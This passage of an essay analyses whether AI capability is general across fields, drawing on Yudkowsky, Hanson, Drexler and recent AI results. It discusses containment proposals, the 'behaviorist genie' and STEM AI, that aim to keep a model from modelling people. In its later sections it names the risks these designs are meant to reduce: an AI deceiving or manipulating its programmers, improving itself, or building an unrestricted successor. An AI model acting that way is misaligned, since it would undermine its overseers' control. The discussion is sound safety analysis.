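1. Humans far surpass chimpanzees in a huge variety of fields, including ones that our ancestors never encountered, such as spaceflight and number theory.
2. Evolution cannot have prepared us for each of these fields separately, so we must use some shared set of abilities in all of them.
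3. The most natural way to build an AI that is very strong in a difficult field is to give it general abilities of this kind.
4. Therefore, an AI that is very strong in one difficult field will probably be close to strength in many others.

Our brains are only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so a modest biological difference seems to have made us better at almost everything. Yudkowsky doesn't identify the shared abilities, and allows that there may be many. He also accepts that some tasks have specialised solutions, since programs can play Go at a superhuman level without general intelligence.

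Yudkowsky thinks we tend to underestimate how much different fields have in common. An ancient Greek would have seen little resemblance between captaining a ship and forging a sword, but someone who knows about the brain might suspect that both rely on the cerebellum to correct movements as they happen. Because we still don't fully understand the brain, he expects future discoveries to reveal more of these connections, and concludes that we should already assume they exist. But discoveries can also reveal hidden differences. For example, few people would have guessed that a machine could be excellent at mathematics and still miscount the objects in a picture.

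This argument doesn't depend on the general factor in test scores. Yudkowsky compares studying that factor to studying why some pigeons fly better than others. An inventor who wants to build the first aeroplane needs to know how birds fly at all. The strong correlations on AI leaderboards therefore support his view only indirectly.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes might have made them much better at both (Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*). AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early, and progress should be more gradual. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because they aren't general. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no animal evolved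 separate skills for all of these. Humans evolved to make hand axes and outwit each other, and the same brains turned out to be capable of all three.

Christiano's objection is a good reason not to expect AI to improve as suddenly as our ancestors did. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that different fields rely on shared abilities. If a few small changes could have made chimpanzees better at science, technology and passing on culture all at once, those skills must have something in common.

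Premise 3 is easier to dispute. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an older essay, questions whether the best way to achieve a goal in one field is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise, noting that computers mastered chess and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that excellence at one type of task does not justify assuming broad ability. Both points are correct about systems like AlphaZero but less persuasive about difficult open-ended work such as programming, where the strongest systems mostly have general training.

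### Hanson's argument from small innovations

Hanson starts from the history of innovation:

1. In most fields, most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances.
2. AI research is probably no exception.
3. One team could pull far ahead of the others only by making an unusually large advance.
4. Therefore, AI progress will probably be spread across many teams and systems.

Hanson's most concrete evidence comes from citations. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he cites a finding that citations follow the same distribution in most disciplines if one divides each paper's count by the average for its discipline and year. For example, if papers average 10 citations in one field and 50 in another, a paper with 40 in the first and one with 200 in the second both have four times the average, and about the same fraction of papers reach that level in each field. If AI research depended unusually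 heavily on a few huge advances, Hanson would expect its most important papers to receive an unusually large share of citations.

The shared curve doesn't by itself show that advances are small, since every field could depend on a few large ones. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson adds that the most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. He also says that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and that the largest jumps were only a small part of the total improvement.

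Citations may still be a poor measure of the size of an advance. Suppose three discoveries in one field have values of 1, 2 and 3, and three in another have values of 1, 2 and 100. If researchers cite a discovery according to its rank within the field, both fields will have the same pattern of citations. Hanson acknowledges this possibility but considers it unlikely, and suggests that data on patent values would be more directly relevant.

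The size of an advance can also differ from the size of its effect. A reader of Hanson's post gives the example of the first nuclear bomb, which depended on many small improvements. None of them produced an explosion by itself, but together they raised the maximum yield from zero to 22 kilotons. Small advances in AI research could likewise combine to produce a sudden jump in what a system can do.

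Yudkowsky's main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human knowledge of the game and became stronger than the programs that had used it. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, should barely change our estimate of how often such events happen. He said two in a row would be stronger evidence. AlphaFold 2's wide lead over its rivals in 2020 might count as another large advance. But each system pulled ahead in a single domain and could not transfer its lead to another.

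Hanson's claim about innovations doesn't require separate domains, since a small improvement in how neural networks learn might help a model with every subject. His view of the mind comes closer to requiring them, because he thinks intelligence consists mainly of many tools that are not fully general. He also says human language and culture seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear change in its basic design. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's second premise, because such improvements could each be useful in many fields.

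In the same interview, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Progress since 2019 makes that estimate look much too long, but it doesn't refute his first premise, because many small advances can add up quickly.

### Drexler's argument from tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes that AI will develop as a growing collection of services, such as translating documents, designing parts and testing software. His argument has four steps:

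1. People can divide complicated work, including AI research itself, into tasks with limited goals.
2. Doing a task is separate from learning to do it, so a system can perform one task without being able to teach itself others.
3. Some services can develop new services.
4. Therefore, a collection of services could eventually do whatever a general AI could do, without any single system that pursues broad goals and improves itself.

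The second premise is true of many existing systems. A developer can train a network to translate, stop the training, and run copies of it for years without the copies learning anything new. People, by contrast, learn as they work.

Drexler allows each service to know about things outside its task. He points out that extensive knowledge of the world can improve translation. A good translator may need to know some medicine, law and cookery, but can use that knowledge only to translate. His argument therefore depends on separating tasks, and could hold even if knowledge had no natural divisions.

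In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson distinguishes Drexler's claim about tasks from his own claim about innovations, either of which could be true without the other.

| | Separate systems for separate tasks | One system for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Many small advances | Chess programs that improve gradually over decades | A general model that gets slightly better with each version |
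| A few large advances | AlphaFold 2 | An AI that becomes strong in most fields after a single discovery |

Hanson also describes several criticisms of Drexler. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects services to come first but single systems to overtake them, because training one network to do a whole job has usually worked better than joining specialised parts. Another critic argues that if many services need similar abilities, combining the services will be more efficient. Peter McCluskey gives the example of curing cancer. People who have to divide the problem into parts and check each one might find a cure hours or months later than a single agent would, which gives them a reason to use the agent.

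Hanson compares these criticisms to old predictions that a few giant firms would take over the economy. Firms buy some work from others and tend to keep work that needs close coordination in-house. He thinks similar considerations will limit the size of AI systems. The comparison is useful, but buying a part from another firm is cheaper only if that firm has some advantage in making it. Other systems may have few such advantages over a general model that has already learned a thousand tasks.

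### What general pretrained models changed

Drexler's report appeared just before general language models became important. Readers can easily take it as a prediction that developers would train a new system for each task, which would now be very wasteful.

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and training a separate system from scratch for each one costs $100 million. Automating all of them costs $100 billion, and companies will probably begin with the most profitable. If a company can instead train one general model for $10 billion and adapt it to each task for $1 million, the total falls to $11 billion, most of which the company pays before automating the first task. Once the general model exists, even much less profitable tasks become worth automating, so automation may reach many fields at nearly the same time.

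The high initial cost also means that few companies can afford to compete, so many services may depend on a handful of general models. This weakens both Hanson's conclusion and the simple picture of one system per task. A fault in one of these general models could then appear in every service that companies build from it. Companies would still have a reason to specialise, since a smaller model that does one task is cheaper to run.

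Drexler has since acknowledged that language models are very different from anything he had expected, and that they weaken his earlier argument that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. But he maintains that the services model fits current AI quite well, because developers use fine-tuning and prompts to give general models particular roles, and on this view general ability makes such specialisation easier.

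Under this reply, tasks remain divided, but abilities are much less so. If a company uses a general model as a translator, the model may still be able to write malicious software. Its role limits what people ask it to do, and perhaps what it tends to do, but not necessarily what it can do.

### Separate knowledge, shared learning

Two bodies of knowledge can be separate without an AI having to acquire them separately or at very different times. The ideas of organic chemistry and contract law rarely draw on each other, but the same student could learn either subject using the same ability to read, remember and notice her mistakes.

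The 1,000 tasks in the example could be equally unrelated. The general model can help with all of them even if learning one makes none of the others easier. If adapting the model cost $95 million per task instead of $1 million, the total would be $105 billion, and separate systems would be cheaper. Which approach is cheaper depends on how much of the learning is shared, and a map of the links between ideas cannot show that.

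Some conclusions survive this distinction better than others.

| Conclusion | Does it follow if bodies of knowledge are separate? |
|---|---|
| An AI can be expert in one field and ignorant of another | Yes, until it studies the other field |
| AI will advance one field at a time | No, because developers can teach one general learner many fields at once |
| An AI that lacks a field will take a long time to learn it | No, this depends on the learner and on the available material |
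| No AI will pull far ahead of the others | No, this depends on the size of advances and on who has access to them |
| Developers can divide work among systems with narrow roles | This doesn't require separate knowledge, as Drexler's translation example shows |
| Developers can make an AI safe by leaving out a dangerous field | Only if the AI cannot learn the field later or work it out |

The distinction helps Yudkowsky, because his conclusion requires only that fields share a way of learning. It also limits his conclusion, because a system that is able to learn a skill may still need a lot of material to acquire it. The language model trained on text from before 1931, for example, had general competence but could barely program.

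Fields can also advance at different speeds because their results take different amounts of time to check. A computer can check a proof in Lean immediately, but a doctor may have to wait years to see whether a treatment works. A general learner would probably master mathematics sooner than medicine, even if the two subjects were equally difficult and equally connected to other fields.

### Cars, aeroplanes, theorems and people

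Arbital lists three predictions that researchers are likely to disagree about. All three apply to an AI with a straightforward design, with nothing added to stop it from learning a particular subject.

The general models of 2026 can't cleanly show whether an AI that is good at designing cars would be very close to learning to design aeroplanes, because their pretraining text covers both. If such a model can help with both kinds of design, learning about cars may have helped it with aeroplanes, or it may have learned each from its own texts. A better test would remove aeroplanes from the training data, teach car design to only one of two otherwise identical models, and measure how much further training each needed to design a good wing.

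The answer probably depends on how the AI designs cars. A network that only predicts the air resistance of car bodies might need many new examples to deal with wings. An AI that can choose materials, run simulations and work out why a design failed would already have much of what it needs to design them. Yudkowsky's prediction is plausible for the second AI but less so for the first, even though the first is also good at part of car design.

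**From cars to theorems.** Yudkowsky next asks whether the first artificial general intelligence to surpass people at designing cars, including their software, would be at least as good as people at inventing mathematical proofs. The evidence here is much stronger. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's general model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement that he found the proof "working with Claude".

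The proof is also a piece of software, with 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives this figure and reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs. Williams also mentions that in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Skill at software and skill at advanced mathematics have therefore arrived together, much as one would expect on Yudkowsky's view.

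The case is strong evidence against the idea that theorem proving needs a system built only for that purpose. It doesn't show that one skill produced the other, since AI companies train their models on both code and mathematics. Alpöge's own expertise may also have contributed a great deal. The case is weaker evidence about an AI trained only to design cars, because writing a proof in Lean is closer to ordinary mathematics than designing an engine is.

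It is unclear whether an AI with superhuman ability to design cars would need to think about most of the facts and ideas required to understand and manipulate people. The usual way of building a capable model teaches it about psychology, along with nearly everything else in its training text, but this doesn't show that engineering requires such knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that much of engineering doesn't require an understanding of human psychology. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without using any knowledge of human motives. Han and colleagues found that altering a language model's neurons for reasoning about people hardly affected its performance on other kinds of task. But a car designer has to predict how drivers will react to a warning light and whether pedestrians will notice a quiet engine. An AI could handle some of this with simple measurements, such as typical reaction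 times. Designing a whole car that people can use safely probably requires some psychology, though much less than manipulating people does.

The three predictions are about different kinds of closeness. The aeroplane prediction concerns how much more an AI would have to learn, the theorem prediction concerns which abilities AI will gain together, and the psychology prediction concerns what an ability requires. Evidence for one is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others.

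### An AI that does not model minds

Yudkowsky imagines someone who hopes to make AI safe by building an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things. He compares this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. More serious proposals choose a domain that might be easier to leave out, most often knowledge of human minds.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that understands physical objects and technology but can model minds only in simple, approved ways. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what happens inside people's heads.

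The restriction is meant to prevent several problems. An AI that cannot model its programmers in detail would find it hard to deceive or manipulate them. It would also be less likely to simulate people so accurately that the simulations were conscious and could suffer. If the restriction also covered the AI's own mind, the AI might have more trouble improving itself. It could still do important engineering work.

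The AI would need a reliable way to detect when it was starting to model a person, which is difficult because people affect so much of what an engineer studies. A model of traffic, electricity demand or a factory's output is partly a model of human behaviour. Arbital contrasts this with a ban on modelling distant alien civilisations. No visible aliens affect the things an AI has to predict, so it could leave them out without damaging the rest of its knowledge. In Herbert Simon's terms, the links between aliens and engineering are as weak as possible, while those between people and engineering are often strong.

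People could enforce the restriction by approving every new subject before the AI could think about it. This would require constant supervision, especially if, every second, the AI proposed a new subject involving people. The AI would also be worse at understanding what its users want, so they would have to specify tasks more carefully.

In a comment reproduced by Arbital, Christiano doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also finds it hard to imagine an AI that is safe until it begins to think about people. If thinking about people were enough to make an AI dangerous, he would suspect a deeper fault that would eventually cause trouble in some other way. This is a strong objection to relying on the restriction alone, but a weaker one to using it as an extra precaution, because an AI with a hidden fault would probably do less harm if it were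 bad at deceiving people.

### An AI confined to science and engineering

A related proposal, STEM AI, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also inspect the model's internal workings for reasoning about other subjects. STEM AI permits only a few domains, whereas the behaviourist design tries to exclude one domain from a broadly capable AI.

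The case for a STEM AI depends largely on keeping it ignorant of people. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, observe that much safety research does the opposite, by having an AI learn human values from what people do and say. MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter*, from the research institute where Garrabrant worked, reports their view that researchers should prioritize approaches that work well without human models. Even without knowledge of people, a STEM AI could be very valuable, since advances in protein design or materials might cure diseases and create new industries.

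Some knowledge of people is harmless, however. A program that predicts how many passengers will take the 8 a.m. train contains a model of human behaviour, but it is far from able to manipulate people. The case for excluding all knowledge of people is strongest for a general learner, which might extend a simple model of human behaviour into a detailed one.

The most direct objection is that people may need the missing domain. Much AI safety work involves understanding what people want and how they might be deceived, and a STEM AI could not help with that without leaving its permitted domains. It might speed up the development of powerful technology, including more powerful AI, without making that technology safer. Human supervision creates another difficulty, because an AI that learns from people's corrections also learns something about the people who make them.

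The model might also deduce what its developers left out. Scientific problems reveal things about the people who wrote them, such as which diseases they study and which units they use. From these, a capable model might infer that it has human users and something about their interests. That is still far from knowing how to deceive a particular person, and the filtering experiments suggest that models do not easily reconstruct a whole field from related ones. But those experiments used fairly small models, and the builders of a STEM AI would want it to be exceptionally good at inference. Such an AI could also design another AI without the same limits, even if it never thought about people itself.

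Existing systems show the appeal and the drawbacks of this approach. AlphaFold is a kind of STEM AI for a single problem. NanoProof, the prover trained from scratch on mathematics, was much weaker than one built on a large language model, although it also used far less computing power. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general language model. Removing human psychology from such a model's training text would be much harder than removing medicine, because people appear in nearly everything that people write.
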